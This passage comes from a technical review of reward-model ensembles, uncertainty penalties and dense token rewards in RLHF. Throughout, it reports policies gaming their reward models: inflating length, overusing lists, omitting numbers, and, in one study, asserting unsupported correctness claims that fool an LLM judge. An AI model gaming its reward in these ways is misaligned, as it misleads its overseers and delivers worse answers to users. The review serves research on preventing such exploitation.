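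The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, so a developer would have had no reason to choose one over another. At 3 billion parameters, accuracy averaged 71.4% for Reddit summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% for dialogue (standard deviation 0.6 points).

The reward models diverged when Eisenstein and colleagues used them for optimization. The team calls this underspecification, meaning that many reward models fit the training data equally well but give different scores to text unlike that data. To measure it, the team had one reward model choose the best of 64 summaries and the others score its choices. The table shows the average scores at 3 billion parameters.

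| Reward model that scores the summary | One random summary | Best of 64 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that chose it | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.21 |
| Same pretraining, different fine-tuning seed | 0.67 | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| Different pretraining seed | 0.67 | 2.35 | 1.68 |

Measured with reward models from a different pretraining seed, about a quarter of the gain, 0.53 points, was not real. Reward models from the same pretrained network detected only 0.25 points of this exaggeration. This supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion. Changing the fine-tuning seed does produce different mistakes, but many mistakes come from pretraining, and ensemble members with the same pretrained network share those.

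When two reward models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they agreed 57% of the time if they had the same pretraining and 40% if they didn't. Random picks would agree 6% of the time. During reinforcement learning, the reward models' rankings of the policy's answers became less similar, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

Coste and colleagues' simulation also showed underspecification. The proxy reward model with the highest loss on held-out data didn't overoptimize in best-of-n sampling, while others with lower losses did. Held-out tests therefore can't identify a single robust model to use instead of an ensemble.

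### How much ensembles help with human labels

Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models and used them to choose the best of 64 summaries or 32 dialogue replies. For ensembles whose members had 3 billion parameters, the table shows how often a larger T5 reward model scored the chosen answer above an ordinary answer from the starting policy.

| | Summaries, fine-tuning seeds | Summaries, pretraining seeds | Dialogue, fine-tuning seeds | Dialogue, pretraining seeds |
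|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 85.3% | 77.9% | 77.9% |
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |

Every ensemble beat the average single model, and varying the pretraining seed always helped more than varying only the fine-tuning seed. For summaries, using the mean improved results by 4.7 points with different pretraining seeds and by 2.0 points with only different fine-tuning seeds.

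The mean did best in all four columns, although it was the rule that overoptimized in Coste and colleagues' simulation. The size of the reward models may explain this. Conservative rules protect against a member whose score is very wrong, which is more common with small models and noisy labels. Coste and colleagues mostly used proxy reward models with 44 million parameters. Among the T5 models, the conservative rules also did slightly better on summaries at the smaller sizes. When the members are larger and more consistent, ignoring the higher scores mainly discards information.

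Reinforcement learning optimizes more strongly against an ensemble than best-of-n does. The table shows the average score the larger reward model gives to dialogue policies trained with the smallest T5 reward models. The ensembles use the mean of their members' scores.

| KL weight | Single model | Fine-tuning seeds | Pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
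| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the choice of reward model hardly matters. With the weakest penalty, all three policies get worse, but the one trained on reward models with different pretraining seeds loses far less quality. Larger models also help. At 3 billion parameters, the policies trained on ensembles are still improving at a penalty weight of 0.01, while the policy trained on a single reward model has begun to get worse.

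These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles and may share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation for the largest reward models using PaLM 2, a general language model from Google that had not been trained on this data. The ensembles again did better than single models, but this evaluation showed more overoptimization in reinforcement learning, with win rates falling as the policies moved further from their starting point.

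On the third task, factual news summaries, ensembles helped only a little and the pretraining seed made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that every reward model had learned the same simple shortcut of favoring short summaries.

### Exploits that every member rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked at what the policies were writing. They identified five habits that grew far beyond anything in the starting policy or the preference data, even though the policies had trained on ensembles with different pretraining seeds:

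- In dialogue, the share of replies formatted as lists rose to about 50%. In the preference data it was about 8%.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- The longest passage that these summaries had in common with the original post also doubled.
- News summaries trained for factual consistency became much shorter.
- They also contained fewer numbers. A summary that leaves out the figures can't get them wrong.

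Policies trained on single ensemble members changed in the same directions. The list format was about equally common among preferred and rejected replies, so the data gave no obvious reason to reward it. By contrast, the preferred Reddit summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones, and training amplified this difference.

Ensembles capture uncertainty well for close decisions but tend to underestimate it far from their training data. Suppose five reward models have learned from short answers that each extra 100 tokens is worth 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 points. At 1,000 extra tokens, the bonuses range from 9 to 11 points, so even taking the lowest score adds 9. The variance is only 0.4, so a variance penalty with λ = 0.5 subtracts 0.2 points from the mean. The penalized reward keeps rising until the answer has 25,000 extra tokens, because all five models reward length and differ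 only slightly in how much.

### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles can practically eliminate overoptimization, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that they only reduce it. Their conclusions probably differ mainly because of the labels. In the simulation by Coste and colleagues, proxy models made errors because they were too small to imitate the gold model or had learned from randomly flipped labels, which didn't favor any particular style. Human annotators share tastes, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, and every ensemble member learns them. Simulations with a gold model leave these errors out.

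The studies also trained their policies differently. Coste and colleagues tracked quality during training. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each KL weight until it had roughly converged, since a policy measured earlier may not yet exploit all of the reward model's errors. This can't explain the whole difference in their results, because Coste and colleagues' ensembles also remained stable in the longer run.

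The disagreement is harder to explain because the study with the stronger ensembles had, if anything, the more pessimistic results. Coste and colleagues varied only the fine-tuning seed. Eisenstein and colleagues also varied the pretraining seed, which worked better in almost every comparison, but the policies still found exploits. They also examined the policies' habits directly, because an average score can hide them.

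### What shared errors cost

The objection that members share errors has a simple mathematical form. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider J reward models whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ with one another. The error of their mean score then has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

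This equals the variance for a smaller number of fully independent models, the effective number:

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

The average disagreement among the members, measured as their variance, is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J. It assumes that any constants are the same for all members. With σ² = 1, the formulas give:

| Correlation of errors | Effective number, 5 members | Effective number, 100 members | Error variance of the mean, 5 members | Disagreement, 5 members |
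|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.98 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging a hundred members reduces error variance less than averaging two independent ones. As the correlation rises, the ensemble becomes less reliable while its members appear to agree more. Low disagreement can therefore mean that the members are accurate or that they are all wrong in the same way.

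Afrin and Shihab prove that it is impossible to distinguish these cases from the scores alone. All five members scored answer C close to 4. Its true quality might be 4, with almost no error in the scores, or 1, with every score about 3 too high. The scores would be the same either way, so we couldn't use any combining rule or measure of disagreement to determine which is true.

If the errors are roughly normal, or have tails no heavier than that, best-of-n selects an answer whose score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v log n) on average, where v is the error variance of the mean score, leaving out any constant offset for the prompt. For 1,000 samples and σ² = 1, this limit is 3.7 points for a single reward model and 2.9 for the mean of five models with a correlation of 0.5. Adding more models with the same correlation could lower it only to 2.6.

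*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a more optimistic proof that averaging reduces reward hacking. The proof treats the ensemble's members as independent draws from one distribution, which reasonably describes reward models trained with different seeds. But independent training runs can still share a bias. Adding members brings their average closer to the average of all possible runs, so if every run produces a model that scores lists too highly, the ensemble will too.

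To measure the shared error, developers need information from outside the ensemble, such as human ratings or a program that checks answers. But if noise lowers an answer's outside rating by one point, every member appears to rate that answer one point too high, which looks exactly like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend two outside measures with unrelated errors, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

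### Combining unrelated models

Evidence from outside reward modeling suggests that models from different companies may still have many errors in common, although they should make a better ensemble if shared pretraining causes shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. A vote can also lose to the best model because weaker models outnumber it, but the 87% figure shows that the errors were far from independent.

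*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) tested unrelated models under optimization. Qwen3-4B was trained on school mathematics problems without seeing the correct answers. A language model read each solution and was asked whether the answer was correct, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". When Qwen3-4B judged its own solutions, its accuracy rose from about 30% to above 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to claim, without support, that its answer was the only logical conclusion, and the judge scored these claims highly.

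The researchers then averaged the log-probabilities of "Yes" from four judges: Qwen3-4B itself, Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral Nemo. Averaging logarithms is fairly conservative. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is −1.16, lower than the −0.69 for a solution that all four rate at 50%. A policy therefore scores well only if nearly all the judges rate its solution highly. The reward rose more smoothly than with one judge, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had found new ways of writing wrong solutions that most of the judges accepted.

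This is only one experiment with small models, and the judges were language models answering a question, with no training on preference pairs. Reward models fine-tuned from four different families might share fewer weaknesses, or more if they were all trained on the same preference data. Still, the result shows that choosing judges from different companies isn't enough to make their errors independent.

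Giving one judge the correct answers to some of the problems helped more than adding three judges. When Rentschler and Roberts gave a single judge the correct answers to 10% of the problems, accuracy remained stable throughout the long run. With answers to only 1%, it declined slightly. A response that assures the judge it is correct may fool the judge on other problems, but it gets no reward when the judge can see that the answer is wrong. This is easy to set up in mathematics, where the problems have known answers. For open-ended writing, the closest equivalent is a fresh human label, which costs more and reintroduces the annotators' shared tastes.

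## Can uncertainty be estimated without training several full models?

At 16 bits per weight, an ensemble of five reward models with 8 billion parameters each takes 80 gigabytes of memory, on top of the memory for the policy. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, timed reward models of 1.1 billion parameters. A single model took about an hour to train and 0.38 seconds to score a batch of 32 answers, while an ensemble of four took about four hours and 1.54 seconds.

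Some methods train only a small part of the network several times, calculate the uncertainty of a single network, or merge several networks into one. They save computation by making the ensemble's members share more, which also limits how much the members' predictions can differ.

### Too little data or divided annotators?

A reward model's prediction of which of two answers people prefer can be uncertain for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from training on too few similar comparisons, and more labels would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real disagreement among annotators, which more labels would only confirm. Only epistemic uncertainty suggests that the score may be wrong, because equal scores are correct when annotators split evenly on a pair.

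*RewardUQ* uses a standard formula to separate the two. Suppose several versions of a reward model each predict a probability pᵢ that an annotator will prefer the first answer, and p̄ is their average. Then

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\mathrm{Var}(p_i)+\mathrm{mean}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]$$

The first term on the right comes from too little data and the second from disagreement among annotators. If every version predicts 50%, the terms are 0 and 0.25. If half the versions predict 90% and the other half 10%, the average is still 50%, but the terms are 0.16 and 0.09, so most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing which version is right.

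The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement among annotators as randomness in the label, so the score is uncertain only because data is limited. Multiple heads, LoRA adapters, dropout and Bayesian heads are meant to estimate this kind of uncertainty. Other reward models predict a range of scores for each answer, which can represent an answer that some people love and others dislike. Predicted quantiles are one such range and mainly measure the spread of opinion, while merging weights measures neither that spread nor the uncertainty from limited data.

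### Several heads on one network

The ensemble that needs the least compute attaches several scalar heads to one network, so a single pass produces all the scores. If the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, each extra linear head adds about 4,096 weights to a network with billions.

Ahmed and colleagues compared three heads on a shared network with three separate reward models. They trained policies with PPO, using the lowest of the three scores as the reward. The policy and the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold reward model had 6.7 billion. The two ensembles reached similar gold scores, and the shared network needed one epoch of training, compared with three for the separate models.

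The heads' scores can reflect only what the shared network represents. If a correct date and a wrong one lead to the same hidden state, each head gives both answers the same score. Linear heads on a frozen network also tend to become identical, because the training loss normally has a single best solution. Ahmed and colleagues trained the shared network along with the heads. *RewardUQ* instead freezes the network, uses 20 small two-layer networks as heads, and can penalize each head for moving away from its random starting weights. With this penalty, the heads stay near their different starting weights where the training pairs provide little evidence, so their scores differ.

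Gleave and Irving found that disagreement between ensemble members with the same pretrained network predicted their errors poorly. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that this finding may not apply to their data, which contains more open-ended questions than the summaries Gleave and Irving used. They did not test this explanation directly.

### LoRA adapters and dropout

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a network's weights and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the correction can be the product of a 4,096 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 4,096 matrix. That requires 131,072 new weights, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in the original.

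An ensemble of eight adapters, as in *RewardUQ*, needs little more memory than one reward model, but it saves little scoring time compared with eight full models. Each adapter changes the hidden states throughout the network, so an answer has to pass through the whole network eight times.

LoRA adapters can learn different features of the text, while separate linear heads can only weigh the same features differently. Fu and Xue cite a 2024 comparison in which LoRA ensembles were harder to exploit than ensembles of linear heads. But all the adapters start from the same pretrained network. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that work on LoRA ensembles and weight averaging has covered only members that differ in fine-tuning, while the members of their own best ensembles also differed in pretraining.

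Dropout sets randomly chosen numbers in the hidden state to zero. Developers usually apply it during training to reduce overfitting, but if they leave it on during scoring, the same answer gets a slightly different score each time. *RewardUQ* applies 20 random dropout masks just before the output layer. The score is the scaled log-ratio of the answer's probability under a DPO-trained model to its probability under the reference model.

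These 20 versions differ only in which numbers the mask removes, so they share all their trained weights. For a simple linear head with weights wᵢ and hidden state zᵢ, the variance of the score at a dropout rate of q is

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_i (w_i z_i)^2$$

This formula doesn't include the number of training pairs, so the estimate may not shrink as data accumulates. Raising the dropout rate from 5% to 10% roughly doubles the variance, even though the reward model's actual uncertainty has not increased. The rate therefore needs to be tuned on held-out data, and *RewardUQ* does this.

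### A Bayesian linear head

A Bayesian head considers all the linear heads that could plausibly explain the training labels. The network stays frozen, and the score is r = θᵀz, where z is the hidden state and θ the head's weights. Before training, each weight has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/λ. After training, the method approximates the remaining uncertainty about θ with another normal distribution, centered on the best fit. The standard deviation of an answer's score is then

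$$u(x,y)=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z},\qquad H=\lambda I+\sum_{\text{pairs}}(z^+-z^-)(z^+-z^-)^\top$$

The matrix H records how the two answers in each training pair differed. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, λ is 1, and there are 99 training pairs, in each of which the answers differ by 1 in the first number and not at all in the second. H then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. An answer with hidden state (1, 0) has an uncertainty of √(1/100) = 0.1, and one with hidden state (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1, because no training pair differed in the second number.

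Scoring takes one pass through the network and one multiplication by a matrix. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the matrix has 16.8 million entries, so the multiplication adds little computation to a pass through billions of weights.

The method leaves out uncertainty about the hidden states themselves. Eisenstein and colleagues make the same objection to calculated uncertainty in general, which reflects the limited number of preference pairs but not what the network learned in pretraining. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) adds that the guarantees for a similar lightweight estimate rest on restrictive assumptions, including that the reward model behaves almost linearly.

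Uncertainty about single answers can also be misleading when comparing them. In the example, answers with hidden states (1, 1) and (0, 1) each have an uncertainty of about 1, but the uncertainty of the gap between their scores is only 0.1 because they differ only in the first number. *RewardUQ* combines the two separate uncertainties when it sets bounds on a preference, so it would treat this well-tested comparison as very uncertain. A developer who uses the scores for best-of-n or GRPO needs the uncertainty of the gap.

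### Comparing the four methods

*RewardUQ* trained heads, LoRA adapters, dropout models and Bayesian heads on three preference datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and tested them on RewardBench. The starting models were ordinary Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The LoRA and dropout methods took more computation, so they were compared only up to 4 billion parameters.

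Each method gives every answer a range of plausible scores. A prediction counts as confident if the two answers' ranges don't overlap. With A for accuracy, C for the share of pairs that are confident and correct, and W for the share that are confident and wrong, the paper ranks the methods by

$$\frac{C}{A+0.2(1-A)}-\frac{W}{(1-A)+0.2A}$$

A reward model with 80% accuracy scores 0.46 on this measure if it is confident and correct on 50% of pairs and confident and wrong on 5%. A model with the same accuracy that is confident on every pair scores 0.40, so a model can still score fairly well without a useful uncertainty estimate.

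The Bayesian head did best in most settings but did worse than the 20 small heads on the dataset with 62,000 pairs. The starting model and its size affected the results most. Bayesian heads and small heads did much better on the Skywork models, which had already learned from millions of preference pairs, than on ordinary Qwen3. On ordinary Qwen3, they did worse than LoRA and dropout, which also train the network beneath the head. Part of Skywork's advantage was higher accuracy, but the share of confident, correct predictions also rose.

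The researchers didn't train any policies, because the details of reinforcement learning could have obscured differences between the uncertainty estimates. The results therefore don't establish which method best prevents a policy from exploiting the reward model.

### How large should the penalty be?

Once a developer has an estimate of uncertainty, the next decision is how much to subtract from the score. Hahami and colleagues derive an answer by treating the reward as a random quantity with distribution p. They imagine an adversary that can replace p with a less favorable distribution Q but pays for moving away from p:

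$$\tilde r=\min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}=-\tau\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big]$$

A smaller τ gives the adversary more freedom. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the expected value of e^(tr) is e^(μt + σ²t²/2). Setting t = −1/τ gives

$$\tilde r=-\tau\left(-\frac{\mu}{\tau}+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau^2}\right)=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau}$$

This is the variance penalty used with ensembles, weighted by 1/(2τ). For an ensemble, the general formula approaches the mean score when τ is very large and the minimum score when τ is close to zero.

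The same paper derives a second formula, which raises an answer's value when its reward is uncertain. It treats e^(r/τ) as proportional to the probability that an answer is optimal and averages this over the possible rewards. This gives τ log E[e^(r/τ)], which equals μ + σ²/(2τ) when the reward is normally distributed. With τ = 1, if an answer is equally likely to have a reward of 0 or 4, the second formula gives it a value of 3.3 and the adversarial formula gives it 0.7. Both formulas give a value of 2 to an answer whose reward is certain to be 2.

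Justifying a penalty for uncertainty therefore requires assuming an adversary in addition to the mathematics. That assumption is reasonable when optimization leads the policy toward the reward model's errors. A bonus for uncertainty can help a developer choose which answers to label next, but in policy training it would push the policy toward the answers whose rewards are most uncertain.

Hahami and colleagues suggest using the policy's KL coefficient β as τ, so that developers don't have to tune a separate penalty. This can make the penalty very large. Fu and Xue use a KL coefficient of 0.01, which would give the variance a weight of 50, a hundred times the highest weight tried for the ensembles in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*. The table shows the effect of smaller weights on an answer that five reward models score 6.0, 1.5, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.5.

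| τ | Weight on the variance | Exact formula | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 2.25 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.72 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1.50 | −17.9 |

The normal approximation falls far below 1.4, the lowest score any of the models gave. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge this problem but still recommend the approximation for small ensembles, because a few scores aren't enough to estimate much about the distribution beyond its mean and variance. Even the variance estimate is typically off by about 71% with five models. Hahami and colleagues also note that τ and β need not be equal, and the paper contains no experiments, so developers will probably still have to tune the penalty.

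### Predicted quantiles and GRPO

Another approach is to train one network to predict the distribution of ratings. Pan and colleagues propose UARM, in which the reward model predicts several quantiles for each answer. The 90% quantile, for example, is the value that 90% of ratings should fall below. When the model is trained to predict this quantile, a prediction 2 points below the actual rating gets a penalty of 1.8, while one 2 points above it gets a penalty of 0.2. This pushes the prediction up until about 90% of ratings fall below it. The median serves as the score, and the distance between a high and a low quantile measures the uncertainty.

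The method needs numerical ratings of single answers instead of preference pairs. Its ranges reflect how much ratings vary among answers that the network represents similarly. This variation includes disagreement among annotators and differences between answers that the network doesn't capture. The ranges don't directly measure uncertainty caused by too little data, because the network can predict a narrow but wrong range for an unfamiliar answer.

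Pan and colleagues use held-out data to adjust the ranges so that they contain the true rating 90% of the time on average. This guarantee applies only if new answers resemble the held-out ones, and they warn that a large shift during policy training could make the ranges unreliable.

In GRPO, the method uses the ranges to give uncertain scores less influence:

$$\tilde A_i=\frac{s^2}{s^2+n_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

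Here nᵢ² is the estimated noise variance of an answer's score, and s² is the variance of the group's scores minus the average noise variance. Pan and colleagues calculate nᵢ by dividing the full width of the range by 1.64. For a normal distribution they should divide half the width, so their noise variance is four times too large.

Their case study of the brief tip shows another weakness. The four scores, including 20 for the wordy answer and 8 for the useful one, have a variance of about 44. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 for the wordy answer and 1 for the others. The wordy answer's advantage then falls from 1.66 to 0.40, but the useful answer's also falls, from −0.15 to −0.22, so training discourages it even more. The method still compares the useful answer with the ordinary group average, which the wordy answer inflates.

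The experiments test only how well the method predicts ratings of helpfulness, overall quality and severity of harm. The table shows each method's mean squared error on the half of the test answers for which its estimated uncertainty was lowest.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, random half | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Dropout | 0.437 | 0.949 | 0.073 |
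| Ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.396 | 0.403 | 0.042 |
| UARM | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

UARM had the lowest error on all three datasets, but only narrowly on the first two. The methods also differ in how they predict the rating, so some of the gain may come from better predictions rather than better estimates of uncertainty. According to the abstract, UARM reduces exploitation and improves the resulting policies, but the paper reports no GRPO training results, and its limitations section leaves broader tests of policy training to future work.

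### Merging several models into one

A developer can also keep the averaging effect of an ensemble but give up measuring uncertainty. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes several reward models and averages their weights into a single network of ordinary size. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would normally produce one that works badly. According to *WARM*, the method relies on the models having the same pretraining, because weights interpolated between two such fine-tuned models also tend to work well.

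Reward models with different pretraining seeds can't be merged, although they made the best ensembles in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Training the models to be merged takes as much compute as training a full ensemble, but scoring takes only as much as for one model. The merged model gives a single score, so developers can't take the minimum of several scores or penalize disagreement between them.

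Fu and Xue's method, UMM-RM, also shortens training. It copies each selected feed-forward layer, one of the main components of a language model, into eight "experts". One expert processes every token, and a router selects two, four or six of the other seven. After the model is trained on preference pairs, the method merges the experts back into one layer, giving the expert that processed every token a weight of 75% and dividing the remaining 25% among the other seven. Training took about two hours, half as long as for the ensemble of four, and the merged model scored answers as quickly as an ordinary one.

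The experts differ less than separate reward models do because they begin as identical copies, share the rest of the network and learn from the same pairs. Still, policies trained with PPO on the four- and six-expert versions generally reached higher gold scores than policies trained on the ensemble or on Fu and Xue's version of WARM. In a comparison judged by GPT-4.1 nano, the policy trained on the six-expert version beat the one trained on the ensemble's mean score on 22.0% of prompts, lost on 17.6% and tied on the rest. The policy trained on the four-expert version won on 11.8% and lost on 17.1%.

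These differences are small, and the reward models were weak. On a helpfulness dataset, the ordinary model ranked 44.6% of pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing, and the six-expert version ranked 57.6% correctly. Merging also didn't always help. With six experts, the merged model's gold score peaked and then declined, while the unmerged version's score generally kept rising.

### Can these methods detect errors that all members share?

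If annotators consistently favor longer answers, heads, adapters and dropout versions will all reward length, just as the members of a full ensemble do. Predicted quantiles for long answers will be high and close together because the ratings were consistently high. Averaging weights doesn't remove the bias either. According to a summary by Montti in *Search Engine Journal*, the WARM paper acknowledges that the method retains some false correlations and biases from the preference data.

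A Bayesian head could even become more certain of a mistaken preference for long answers. Each comparison between a long and a short answer adds to H and lowers the uncertainty about length, whichever answer the annotator chose. Suppose the head has learned that 100 extra tokens are worth 1 point, with an uncertainty of 0.1 points. If the hidden state keeps changing in proportion to length, 1,000 extra tokens add 10 points to the score and 1 point to the uncertainty. Subtracting twice the uncertainty still leaves a bonus of 8 points.

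The Bayesian head can help with a different kind of shared error. If no training pair tested a certain feature, ensemble members with the same pretraining might all reward it by accident. They would agree, but the Bayesian head's uncertainty would be high because it depends on which comparisons are missing from the training data. This works only if the feature shows up in the hidden state, and *RewardUQ* did not test the Bayesian head on answers from an optimized policy.

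Hahami and colleagues mention 2026 work that uses a reward model's uncertainty to decide which answers to send to a stronger language model for judgment. The stronger model adds outside information where uncertainty is high. However, an answer that benefits from a bias in the labels would have low estimated uncertainty, so it would never reach the stronger model. To find such errors, developers would also have to send it some answers with low uncertainty.

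## How can one score for a whole answer be divided among its tokens?

Ensembles and uncertainty penalties change an answer's score, but PPO still receives that score only at the last token. Several methods instead divide a trained reward model's score among the tokens, without new labels or changes to the reward model. The resulting dense reward should make credit assignment easier.

For example, an answer might have three equally long sentences. The first answers the question, the second makes a false claim, and the third gives a useful example. The reward model gives a score of 0 for the prompt alone, 0.6 after the first sentence, −0.2 after the second, and 1.0 for the complete answer. The table shows the credit each sentence would get.

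| Method | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 (false) | Sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Even spreading | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Attention weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Differences between prefixes | 0.6 | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| Shapley values | 0.62 | −0.43 | 0.82 |

Every row adds up to 1.0, apart from rounding. Only the last two methods give the false claim negative credit.

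### Even spreading and attention weights

Spreading the score evenly gives each of an answer's T tokens a reward of r(x,y)/T. This takes no extra computation and adds no information about which tokens were good, but it can still help because of how PPO estimates advantages. When PPO computes a token's advantage, it usually discounts later prediction errors by a factor such as 0.95 per token. If the final score is higher than the value function predicted, a token 100 places earlier gets only 0.6% of that error directly. The rest reaches it gradually, as the value function learns. With even spreading, each token receives part of the score directly.

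Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose giving more of the score to the tokens that the reward model attends to. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different tokens. In the last layer, the final token has an attention weight for every token in the text, and these weights are never negative. The method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), averages them over the layer's attention heads and rescales them to add up to 1 over the answer. Token t then receives

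$$r_t=w\,\alpha_t\,r(x,y)+(1-w)\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]\;r(x,y)$$

Here αₜ is the token's attention weight, and w is the share of the score to redistribute. The last token keeps the rest. The reward model already computes most of this when it scores the answer, so ABC adds almost no computation. But ABC requires the reward model and the policy to split text into the same tokens, which makes it harder to use a public reward model.

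Chan and colleagues tested ABC with PPO on three tasks. GPT-2 wrote positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward model. A 6-billion-parameter model summarized Reddit posts, and a 7-billion-parameter model replied helpfully in dialogue. The table shows the average reward over training, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Ordinary PPO | Even spreading | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
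| Positive film reviews | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summaries | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

In dialogue, spreading the score evenly achieved 0.66 of ABC's 0.77-point gain, so most of the benefit came from having a reward at every token. The attention weights mattered much more for film reviews, where spreading the score evenly did worse than ordinary PPO, while ABC reached ordinary PPO's highest reward in fewer than half as many steps. The differences for summaries are within the margin of error. Because the figures are averages over training, they reflect how fast the policy learned as well as how good it was at the end.

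Dense rewards of any kind were more helpful when answers were longer. When Chan and colleagues forced the film reviews to be longer, up to 140–160 tokens, ordinary PPO became unstable and often lost a good policy it had already found. Training remained stable when the reward was spread evenly across tokens or divided using ABC. The ordinary PPO runs that didn't fail ended up about as good as those with short reviews, and the team did not search extensively for settings that would have prevented the failures.

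An automated judge preferred the ABC dialogue policy's answers to those of ordinary PPO 69% of the time. Chan and colleagues did not report the same comparison with even spreading, so it is unclear how much of this preference is due to the attention weights.

### Differences between successive prefixes

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, apply the reward model's scalar head to every token instead of only the last, which gives a score for each unfinished version of the answer. Each token's credit is the change it makes to that score:

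$$r_t=r(x,y_{\le t})-r(x,y_{\le t-1})$$

In the example, the false claim lowers the score from 0.6 to −0.2, so its credit is −0.8. The third sentence raises the score from −0.2 to 1.0, so its credit is 1.2. The credits add up to r(x,y) − r(x), the final score minus the score of the prompt alone. In a left-to-right model, one pass through the network produces the hidden state of every token, so scoring every prefix only requires applying a small linear head to each hidden state.

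Li and colleagues compared this method, RED, with ordinary PPO and their own runs of ABC. The table shows results on a set of chat questions. The score is the reward model's average on test prompts. The last two columns show how often GPT-4 preferred the trained policy and how often it preferred the model from which training started.

| Starting model | PPO score | ABC score | RED score | PPO wins–losses | RED wins–losses |
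|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 1.46 | −0.43 | 3.48 | 33.5%–31.5% | 59.5%–20.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.97 | 2.48 | 5.63 | 38.0%–25.5% | 44.5%–31.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.16 | not tested | 4.50 | 28.5%–22.0% | 33.5%–28.5% |

RED had the highest reward score with all three models, but GPT-4's verdicts were less clear. With the oldest model, the margin of wins over losses grew from 2 points to 39. With the two newer models it barely changed, because RED had more wins and more losses but fewer ties. RED also had the highest reward scores on Reddit summaries. With LLaMA, GPT-4 preferred RED's summaries over those of the starting model 65.5% of the time, compared with 56.5% for PPO's. With Llama 3, the two methods were about equal.

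Li and colleagues also tried RED with RLOO. If RLOO used only each answer's total reward, as GRPO usually does, dividing that total among the tokens would change nothing, since the score of the prompt alone would cancel. But the score with LLaMA rose from −0.08 to 0.25, so their version presumably uses the token rewards separately, or the gain is due to chance. In an experiment with separate models for helpfulness and harm, adding RED to RLOO raised the helpfulness score from 1.33 to 2.27 but lowered the share of safe answers from 44% to 37%. With PPO, RED made the answers safer in every comparison.

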